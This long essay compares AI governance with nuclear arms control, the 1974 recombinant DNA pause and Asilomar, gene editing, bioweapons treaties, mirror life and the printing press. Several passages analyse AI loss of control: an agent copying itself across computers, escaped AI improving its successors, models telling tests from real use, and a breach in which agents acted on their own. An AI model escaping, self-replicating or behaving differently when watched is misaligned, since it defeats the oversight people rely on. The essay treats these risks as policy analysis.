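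No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several have come close. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the crew of a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons were already there. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes another close call. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellite warning system.

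Getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been about one in five. The rule used in drug trials, 3 divided by the number of cases, gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent a year. The 81 years therefore make a very high yearly risk unlikely, but they are consistent with a risk that nobody would accept from a power station. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63 percent.

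Survivorship bias also affects judgments about nuclear control, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to say that control had failed. The bias is weaker for smaller wars, which would have left plenty of people to record them, so the absence of even one limited nuclear war is real evidence of restraint.

Luck and deterrence are hard to separate, because fear of retaliation affected how people behaved in the near misses. Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed down over Cuba partly because they knew what a war would mean, and Petrov had good reason to hope that the alarm was false. Townhall's war planner credits procedures that never let a machine or a single technician make the final decision. Petrov's case fits only half of this account, because he overruled a machine but was a single officer, and a different officer in his place might have followed the instructions.

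The history of nuclear weapons is also unfinished. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, with plans that include smaller weapons a leader might find easier to use. Rim Country Gazette therefore objects to Khanna's proposal for treating the nuclear threat as already solved.

The nuclear record is also much more informative about misuse of AI than about loss of control, because a warhead has no aims of its own. At least ten governments have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, and none has used one in war for 81 years. A similar result with AI would be very welcome if the danger is mainly what people might do with it. But if building a superintelligence is itself the dangerous step, a system of control that let ten countries build one would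 have failed.

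## The comparison with biotechnology

Physicists had built and used the atomic bomb before governments seriously discussed how to control it. People who want AI companies to hold back therefore often cite biology, where researchers paused some of their work before deciding how to proceed. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some genetic experiments, including ones they wanted to do themselves, and apparently everybody did. Time's *Doomsday* found only one earlier attempt of this kind, Szilard's push for secrecy in 1939. In February 1975 the biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the name "Asilomar" became shorthand for the social responsibility of science.

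The pause did happen, but it covered less and ended sooner than people who cite it tend to suppose.

### The 1974 letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the plasmid, including the foreign gene, along with its own DNA.

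In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But the technique kept improving, and in 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that this experiment did the most to raise both fears and commercial hopes, since it suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene.

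In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they had very little data and were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

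### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume, so the general pause lasted about seven months. They recommended extending the pause only for the most dangerous experiments, although *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes them as recommending an extension of the pause itself. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) list the most dangerous experiments as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

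For everything else, the scientists agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk. Physical containment meant gloves, filters and airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set three levels of biological containment and four of physical containment, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. At the second biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

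The scientists worried about large cultures because many bacteria could survive an escape even if the survival rate were tiny. A dense culture of *E. coli* contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres contain about 10 trillion. If all of them escaped and one in 100 million survived, 100,000 would still be alive. The danger would depend on whether the survivors could multiply.

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. The NIH could withdraw money from anyone who broke the rules, which was a serious threat to a university laboratory but no threat to a company that took no federal money.

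### The citizens of Cambridge

On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, told the scientists to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople, as recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that he feared a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". A residents' committee considered the research worse than nuclear weapons tests, because a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly.

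In July the council voted five to four for a three-month pause. The pause covered only experiments at the two highest physical containment levels, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

The council also wanted a citizens' board to study the question. In a letter to the council, the city manager rejected some people's suggestion to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). Cambridge Day (2026) describes a board of seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None had done biological research. They worked like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony and deliberating for another 25. They unanimously recommended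 that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council made most of their recommendations law and voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

This was the first law of its kind in the United States, and eight other cities and two states followed. When Biogen announced plans for a plant in Cambridge in 1980, the council revived the board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980). About 130 biotech companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs its biosafety committee, thinks clear local rules helped to attract them. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surely helped too, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

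Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that the hearings led people to take the researchers' voluntary pause as an admission that the work was dangerous. The scientists had not expected this. The public may take AI executives' warnings about their own products the same way.

### How the rules relaxed

The NIH had written the guidelines so that it could change them as evidence came in, and most of the evidence was reassuring. In one experiment, published in 1979, researchers fed mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH loosened the guidelines that year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment.

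*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Strict containment can't explain this record, because most of the experiments took place after the rules were relaxed. The original danger was probably small, which means the rules were never tested in a real emergency. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small.

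### A model or a myth

Berg thought Asilomar worked because the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to gain from continuing the research. The public could see that they were acting against their own interests, and journalists at the meeting were free to report the quarrels as well as the conclusions. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves.

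Critics object first to what the meeting left out. According to Yi, David Baltimore, an organiser, opened it by setting aside two subjects, military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* adds that nobody came from the developing world and that the scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Once companies began to sell genetically modified crops, activists, farmers and governments fought over that issue for decades. Berg replied that such uses were still far off in 1975, while researchers were already planning the experiments under discussion. This is a reasonable answer about editing human embryos, which nobody could do for another 40 years,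 but a much weaker one about weapons.

The critics' second objection concerns money. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method of gene cloning. Both men had signed the letter asking others to wait. Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that he would not profit personally, and he later argued that the university could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, in April 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene, going ahead without waiting for permission.

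Others object to scientists making the decision at all. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that such self-regulation keeps the public quiet for a while but creates distrust in the long run, according to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society. This claim is hard to test, because Americans have lost trust in many institutions since 1975 for reasons unrelated to biology.

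The critics mostly accept that the scientists paused their research, but dispute how much credit self-policing deserves for what followed. The scientists started the pause and designed the first rules, but the NIH enforced them through public funding, and Cambridge made them binding on everyone in the city. AI companies that cite Asilomar as an argument for voluntary commitments therefore leave out government's major role in enforcing the rules.

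### Cloning and gene editing

Biologists and governments have since tried to prevent two ways of making children. The first is reproductive cloning. In 1996 scientists in Scotland took the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep's udder and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. After 277 attempts they had one lamb, Dolly, with almost the same DNA as the adult. Dozens of countries banned using the method to make a baby, but the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research and others refused. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites this as a case where people could not resolve an ethical disagreement.

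Even so, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned human baby. Scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so biology is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Restraint has probably lasted because very few people want anything that cloning offers. Couples who can't conceive usually have other options, and a failed experiment could mean a dead or very sick child. AI companies, by contrast, make products that millions of customers want.

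The second is heritable gene editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA so that the child's descendants inherit the change. CRISPR-Cas9, which biologists developed into an editing tool by 2013, makes this fairly easy. A short piece of genetic material guides an enzyme to a matching place in the DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell repairs the cut, often introducing a change. In March 2015 a group of scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on using such tools to make inherited changes. Gizmodo points out that the first two names on their letter were Baltimore and Berg.

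In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. His work broke Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. Scientists again called for a global moratorium in 2019, but this time many leading colleagues opposed it. Over the next two years, the American and British science academies and the World Health Organization recommended conditions for such work but did not strictly recommend a moratorium.

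One determined scientist with a small team was enough to break the agreement. The damage was limited, though, because editing one embryo affects one child and perhaps that child's descendants. If a single team ignored a pause on superintelligence, the people who had complied with it could be harmed as much as the team.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but may keep them for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention has no inspectors.

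The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, but secretly expanded its own weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

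Vermeer says five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined its consensus. Their agreement did not bind the Soviet military, and Baltimore had excluded military uses from the agenda. Vermeer does not class recombinant DNA as dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, partly because of the international norm against biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it should be classed as dual-use. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks people in the 1970s worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

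The convention still does some good, because no government openly defends having biological weapons, and military planners have to hide any programme from their own citizens as well as from rivals. But the Soviet case shows that signing does little to restrain a government when the forbidden work looks like permitted work and nobody can check. A treaty on AI would face the same difficulty, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever model it is training. A large data centre is at least harder to hide than a fermenter, since it can use as much electricity as a city.

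### Mirror life

The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants. The group included researchers who had hoped to create mirror cells, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. They asked scientists not to pursue the goal and funders not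 to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe.

The 2024 call came at a much earlier stage of the research than the one in 1974, when researchers could already do the experiments. The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Two months later, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, including mirror life, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. At later meetings, researchers disagreed about how early to stop. Single mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell.

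In 2026 the agreement is still fairly easy to keep, because nobody has had to give up a mirror bacterium they could make and no industry depends on making one. Mirror life is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to avoid a catastrophic danger before anyone has demonstrated it, but weaker evidence about AI, where companies already earn money from each step towards the systems they fear.

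### Organisms that copy themselves

Biotechnology is a closer comparison than nuclear weapons for loss of control over AI, because organisms copy themselves after release. Unlike a stolen warhead, one escaped virus can become billions without further human help.

In 1995, Australian scientists on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast, were testing a virus that kills rabbits. They kept the animals in quarantine pens, but the virus reached the mainland, probably on flies, and killed about 10 million rabbits in eight weeks. The scientists could have shut down their experiment at any time, but after the escape this would not have stopped the virus.

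The outcome of an escape depends on how many successors each organism leaves. A 10-litre culture might leave 100,000 surviving bacteria. If each leaves half a successor on average, fewer than one will remain after 17 generations, but if each leaves two, there will be about 13 billion. This is why the scientists at Asilomar put so much effort into weak bacteria, which would die out even if the airlocks and filters failed.

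An AI agent that could copy itself onto other people's computers would pose a similar problem. It would spread if each copy made more than one new copy before somebody found and deleted it. In that case, the first escape would matter more than the number of systems involved, and defenders would have to act quickly. People who compare AI with a virus are likely to see this more readily than people who compare it with a bomb.

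The comparison is much weaker on planning. A bacterium doesn't know that anyone is looking for it, so it can't hide or wait for a better moment to leave the laboratory. It also behaves the same whether or not a scientist is watching, so researchers could feed weakened bacteria to animals and trust the result. AI models, however, have become better at telling a test from real use.

Organisms don't improve their own design either. They evolve, but without any aim. In 1950 Australia released another virus, myxoma, which at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. An escaped AI wouldn't necessarily become milder in a similar way, and one that worked on its own successors could even make them better at whatever it was trying to do.

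An escaped AI would be easier to fight than escaped bacteria in one respect. Bacteria can live in soil, water or a human gut, but an AI system needs computers and electricity, and the owners can switch these off if they know it is there.

### What made the pauses workable

Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. He points to the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. The companies ignored it, as did many of its signatories. The 1974 letter also asked for a temporary pause, so something else must explain why the outcomes differed.

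| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small community of researchers, many of whom knew each other | Rival companies in several countries |
| Who paid | Mostly the NIH and similar public bodies | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Money at stake | Little at first, since nobody had a product to sell | Very large, and companies already depend on it |
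| What people had to agree on | Whether certain bacteria could escape and cause disease | Many dangers, from fraud to extinction |
| How to reduce the risk | Better laboratories and weaker bacteria | No agreed method for controlling a superintelligence |

The biologists of 1974 also competed hard for discoveries and prizes, so competition alone does not explain the difference. Berg was upset when Morrow's experiment with Boyer and Cohen beat his own group to gene cloning. But a biologist who waited lost some months and perhaps a prize, while an AI company that waits could lose its customers and investors. A biologist could also expect the NIH to punish a rival who cheated.

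It also mattered that the biologists knew roughly what would let them end their pause. They could build safer laboratories, breed weaker bacteria and test both. AI companies could agree to stop until they know how to control a superintelligence, but nobody knows how long that would take or what test would show they had succeeded. Amodei's proposal to slow down instead of stopping avoids part of this problem, though companies would still have to decide when they could speed up again.

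Berg doubted that his model would work for later controversies. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists acted quickly, before their opponents had become entrenched. He expected such a meeting to fail where people had large financial interests or deep ethical differences, and both are present in AI. Vermeer allows that this might change if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk. The July breach of Hugging Face had some of this effect, at least on Amodei.

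Governments could try to recreate some of these conditions. AI companies have no shared funder, but they depend on the same few chip makers. A government that could cut off a company's chip supply would have power over it much like the NIH had over a university laboratory. It would have to use that power before the company had bought all the chips it needed.

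## The comparison with printing, electricity and other general technologies

People who compare AI with bombs or bacteria usually want tighter control over it, while those who compare it with printing or electricity usually mean to reassure. For example, an article in Persuasion that argues against banning superintelligence places AI in a line of inventions from the printing press and railways to recombinant DNA, all of which societies learned to regulate. The half of Americans who told Gallup that AI is the latest in a long line of advances probably think similarly.

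Written out in steps, the argument from printing is:

1. People feared the printing press when it was new.
2. Societies adapted to it, and the gains were much larger than the harms.
3. AI resembles the printing press in whatever made that outcome possible.
4. Therefore societies will probably adapt to AI and gain from it too.

Some people feared the press. A Venetian scribe, whom Rehman quotes in Engelsberg Ideas, wrote that "the pen is a virgin but the printing press is a whore", though printing also threatened his livelihood. It is harder to say how well societies adapted, and nobody can judge how closely AI resembles printing without knowing why printing turned out well.

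### What printing changed

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened workshops in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two thirds, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011).

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing transformed European thought because it made texts plentiful, uniform and durable. Scribes added new mistakes each time they copied a book, whereas a printer could make a thousand nearly identical copies. Readers in distant cities could therefore discuss the same page and report errors for printers to correct in later editions. An astronomer could compare two rival tables of the planets side by side without travelling between libraries. Eisenstein thought print helped make the Scientific Revolution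 possible and helped Martin Luther's revolt against the Catholic Church last when earlier revolts had not.

Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work and changed the text during a print run. In 1631 the king's printers in London produced a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Johns thought that readers came to trust print only because guilds, booksellers and scientific societies spent generations working out who could print what and whose books to trust.

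Eisenstein attributes many of the benefits of printing to what a press can do, while Johns argues that they depended on institutions that took about two centuries to build. If Johns is right, anyone who cites printing as a reason for calm about AI should explain why people would have as much time to build institutions for AI.

Dittmar measured the economic gains from printing and found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. Printers might have picked cities that were about to grow, so he checked for this in two ways. He found that the printing cities had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500. He also estimated the effect using distance from Mainz, because printers spread outwards from there and nearer cities tended to get a press sooner, whatever their prospects. The estimated effect was still large.

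By one of Dittmar's estimates, a city with an early press was about a fifth larger in 1600 than it would have been without one. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could make good use of printed arithmetic textbooks and accounting manuals. The advantage inland was modest and might have been due to chance. Economists have found no sign of printing in national productivity figures, so even this very useful invention did not make Europe rich quickly.

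### Religious war and witch trials

Jared Rubin also used distance from Mainz in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), and estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Wars between Catholics and Protestants followed in France, the Netherlands and Germany, and the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648, killed millions of people. Dittmar thinks these wars may have cancelled some of the economic gains from printing. In Germany, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others over the long run, and the Dutch printing centre of Leiden lost a third of its people in a Spanish siege.

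Europeans fought wars over religion before Gutenberg's press existed. The Hussites of Bohemia, for example, fought off several Catholic crusades in the 1420s and 1430s. Rulers also had reasons for war besides religion, and Catholic France supported the Protestant side in the Thirty Years' War. Printing probably helped the conflict spread, but nobody can say how many of the deaths would have happened without it.

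Printers also sold instructions for hunting witches. In 1486 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), which told judges how to question, torture and convict suspects. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) studied 553 cities and found that trials tended to follow new editions of the manual and trials in neighbouring cities. Across Europe, courts executed between 40,000 and 60,000 people for witchcraft.

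The worst of the trials came about a century after Kramer's book, so the book can't be the whole explanation. Leeson and Russ's *Witch Trials* (2018) argues that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers and prosecuted witches to show their zeal. If so, printing contributed mainly by helping Protestantism to spread. Printed books also helped opponents of the trials. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published an attack on the trials, arguing that torture would make anyone confess.

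| What happened | When | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer published his manual for witch-hunters | 1486 | 36 |
| Book prices had fallen by two thirds | By 1500 | 50 |
| Luther published his theses against indulgences | 1517 | 67 |
| Cities with early presses grew faster | 1500–1600 | 50–150 |
| Witch trials were at their worst | About 1560–1630 | 110–180 |
| The Thirty Years' War ended | 1648 | 198 |
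| The first scientific journals appeared | 1665 | 215 |

Almost nobody who saw Gutenberg's first Bible lived to see most of these effects. Europe did adapt to printing over two centuries, but that would have been little comfort to someone living in Germany in 1630, during the Thirty Years' War. Readers benefited from cheap books early on, while some of the worst violence came more than a century later. A few good years with a new technology are therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

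### Attempts to contain print

Governments and churches tried for centuries to control what people printed. Craftsmen had their own reasons to keep the technique of casting metal type secret, and Dittmar reports that the earliest known published account of it dates from 1540. Secrecy limited who could print, but it didn't stop presses from spreading, because a craftsman who knew the technique could move to another city and start a business.

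In England, the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, control over most printing in 1557. The company could search workshops and seize illegal books. Later rules required official approval before publication and limited the number of master printers. This system kept presses out of most English towns, but a group of Puritans still mocked the bishops in the Marprelate tracts of 1588 and 1589, printed on a press they moved from house to house. Officials eventually seized the press, but people had already read the tracts. Printers abroad could also smuggle books in. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, partly because many members disliked the company's monopoly, and printers soon set up in other towns.

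The Catholic Church tried to control books across many countries. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, and the Church did not abolish the Index until 1966. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), found that Catholic censorship reduced the printing of banned authors but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

The Index had much less effect where local authorities did not enforce it. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth pending corrections, which it later published. The astronomer Owen Gingerich, who spent decades tracking down surviving copies, found that owners had made the corrections in more than half of the copies in Italy, but in very few elsewhere. The Church banned Galileo's *Dialogue* in 1633, and two years later a printer in Protestant Strasbourg published it in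 Latin, which scholars all over Europe could read.

Many books also claim that the Ottoman sultans banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and again in 1515, but the historian Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence is too weak to show that either ban existed. Nobody has found the decrees, and the story comes from European writers, the earliest of whom wrote decades later. Jewish printers were also working in Istanbul by the early 1500s. If the bans were real, they would be the most successful of all, because no Muslim printer in the empire published a book in Ottoman Turkish until 1729.

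Other explanations are that readers preferred handwritten books, that scribes supplied enough of them, or that rulers and religious scholars discouraged printing in Arabic script without formally banning it. The case shows that a society can know about an important invention for more than two centuries and make little use of it, which counts against the belief that a useful technology always spreads quickly. But it can't prove that banning a useful technology works if nobody knows whether there was a ban.

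English licensing and the Index worked best against presses, which were heavy and belonged to known craftsmen, and worst against books from places the censors didn't control. A government that licensed large data centres would likewise find it easier to control AI developers at home than models from abroad. The censors could tolerate some failures, because a single smuggled pamphlet rarely brought down a government. Someone who worries that one stolen model could make a biological weapon possible would need much stricter control than any censor achieved.

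### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI with electricity more than with printing. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

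Their forecast depends on separating four stages, which Narayanan lists in slides for a World Bank conference as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and a company then builds it into a product, such as a coding assistant. Some people try the product, and much later organisations change how they work. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last one in a hospital that has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

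Electricity is an example of the delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) notes that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, although engineers could already imagine how electricity would transform factories and homes. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains why the change in factories took until the 1920s. Owners did not want to scrap steam-age buildings and machinery that still worked, so at first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the work instead of a central source of power.

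In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added to their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They say that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so governments and employers have many chances to influence the result. They also discuss a 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They and Kokotajlo agree that he was much better at predicting the technology than its effects on society.

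### How fast AI has spread

People have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electricity. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did, and that 88 percent of organisations have adopted AI in some form. In 1899, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, 17 years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened in New York.

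Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures measure the wrong thing, because people can try a product without changing how they work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. After its quick start, ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

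Some of this evidence is now out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything for this to happen, whereas a factory owner in 1900 could not replace a steam engine with a motor on every machine overnight. The Rutgers survey found that daily use had also become common by 2026.

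The forecast that organisations will adapt slowly has held up better. An office where everyone drafts emails with a chatbot counts as having adopted AI, but it may be organised much as it was in 2020. In 2026 it was still unclear how much AI had raised the productivity of whole economies. Electricity also took a long time to raise productivity, so this fits the essay's prediction, but it would also fit a technology that will never raise productivity much.

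Slow adaptation should ease fears about jobs much more than fears about danger. A hospital has to change many routines before AI can replace its clerks, but a criminal needs only one working tool, and no approval, to break into its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb harms that nobody predicted. Resilience, like withdrawing a faulty medicine, works only if people can still respond after the first failure.

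The breach of Hugging Face also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks appear only at deployment, because it happened during an internal test. They could answer that connecting agents to real networks is a kind of deployment. But if such tests count as deployment, their argument no longer implies that governments and employers will have much time between a model's development and its first dangers.

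### Whether AI could speed up its own development

The most important disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even this would not produce superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow experiments and cautious regulators. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (May 2026) that developers might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. His position means he knows a lot about this research but also has a business reason to think it will succeed.

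Eighteen months of evidence can't settle a forecast about decades, but people can decide in advance what would count against it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests asking whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets, schools and courts can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These questions are useful because people on both sides could accept them as tests before knowing the answers.

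In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This may explain why so many people read it, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong, and people could make a similar objection to frightening forecasts that sell books.

### Tools that act on their own

A reader of the newsletter Transformer objects to all such comparisons, arguing that earlier inventions extended human thought or labour, whereas AI replaces the thinking itself. A scribe who lost work to the printing press still had a mind that other employers needed. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over heavy labour, people could turn to mental work, but it is hard to see what they would do if machines took over that too.

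Those objections are mostly about jobs. People who worry about loss of control are more concerned that an AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal, including steps that its owner did not want. A printing press prints nothing until somebody sets the type. A harmful pamphlet needed an author, a printer and someone to carry it, and the authorities could arrest any of them.

Defenders of the comparison answer that people have often thought the new technology of their own time was an exception. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists told President Johnson, in a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machines had begun an era in which production would need very little human labour. By 1969 American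 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent.

This history is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone claims that a machine is unlike all earlier ones. But the 1964 claim was wrong largely because computers could do so little then, and the same claim might be true of a more capable machine. Since the July breach, people also have evidence beyond predictions, because AI agents have acted on their own in a way that no printing press could. Nobody yet knows how much harm this difference will cause.

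### Past panics and who lived to describe them

People who make the argument from printing often add that novels, railways, radio and television also caused panic, and that all of these turned out fine. One problem with this list is that people call a warning a panic after it turns out to be wrong, so a list of past panics will contain almost nothing but false alarms.

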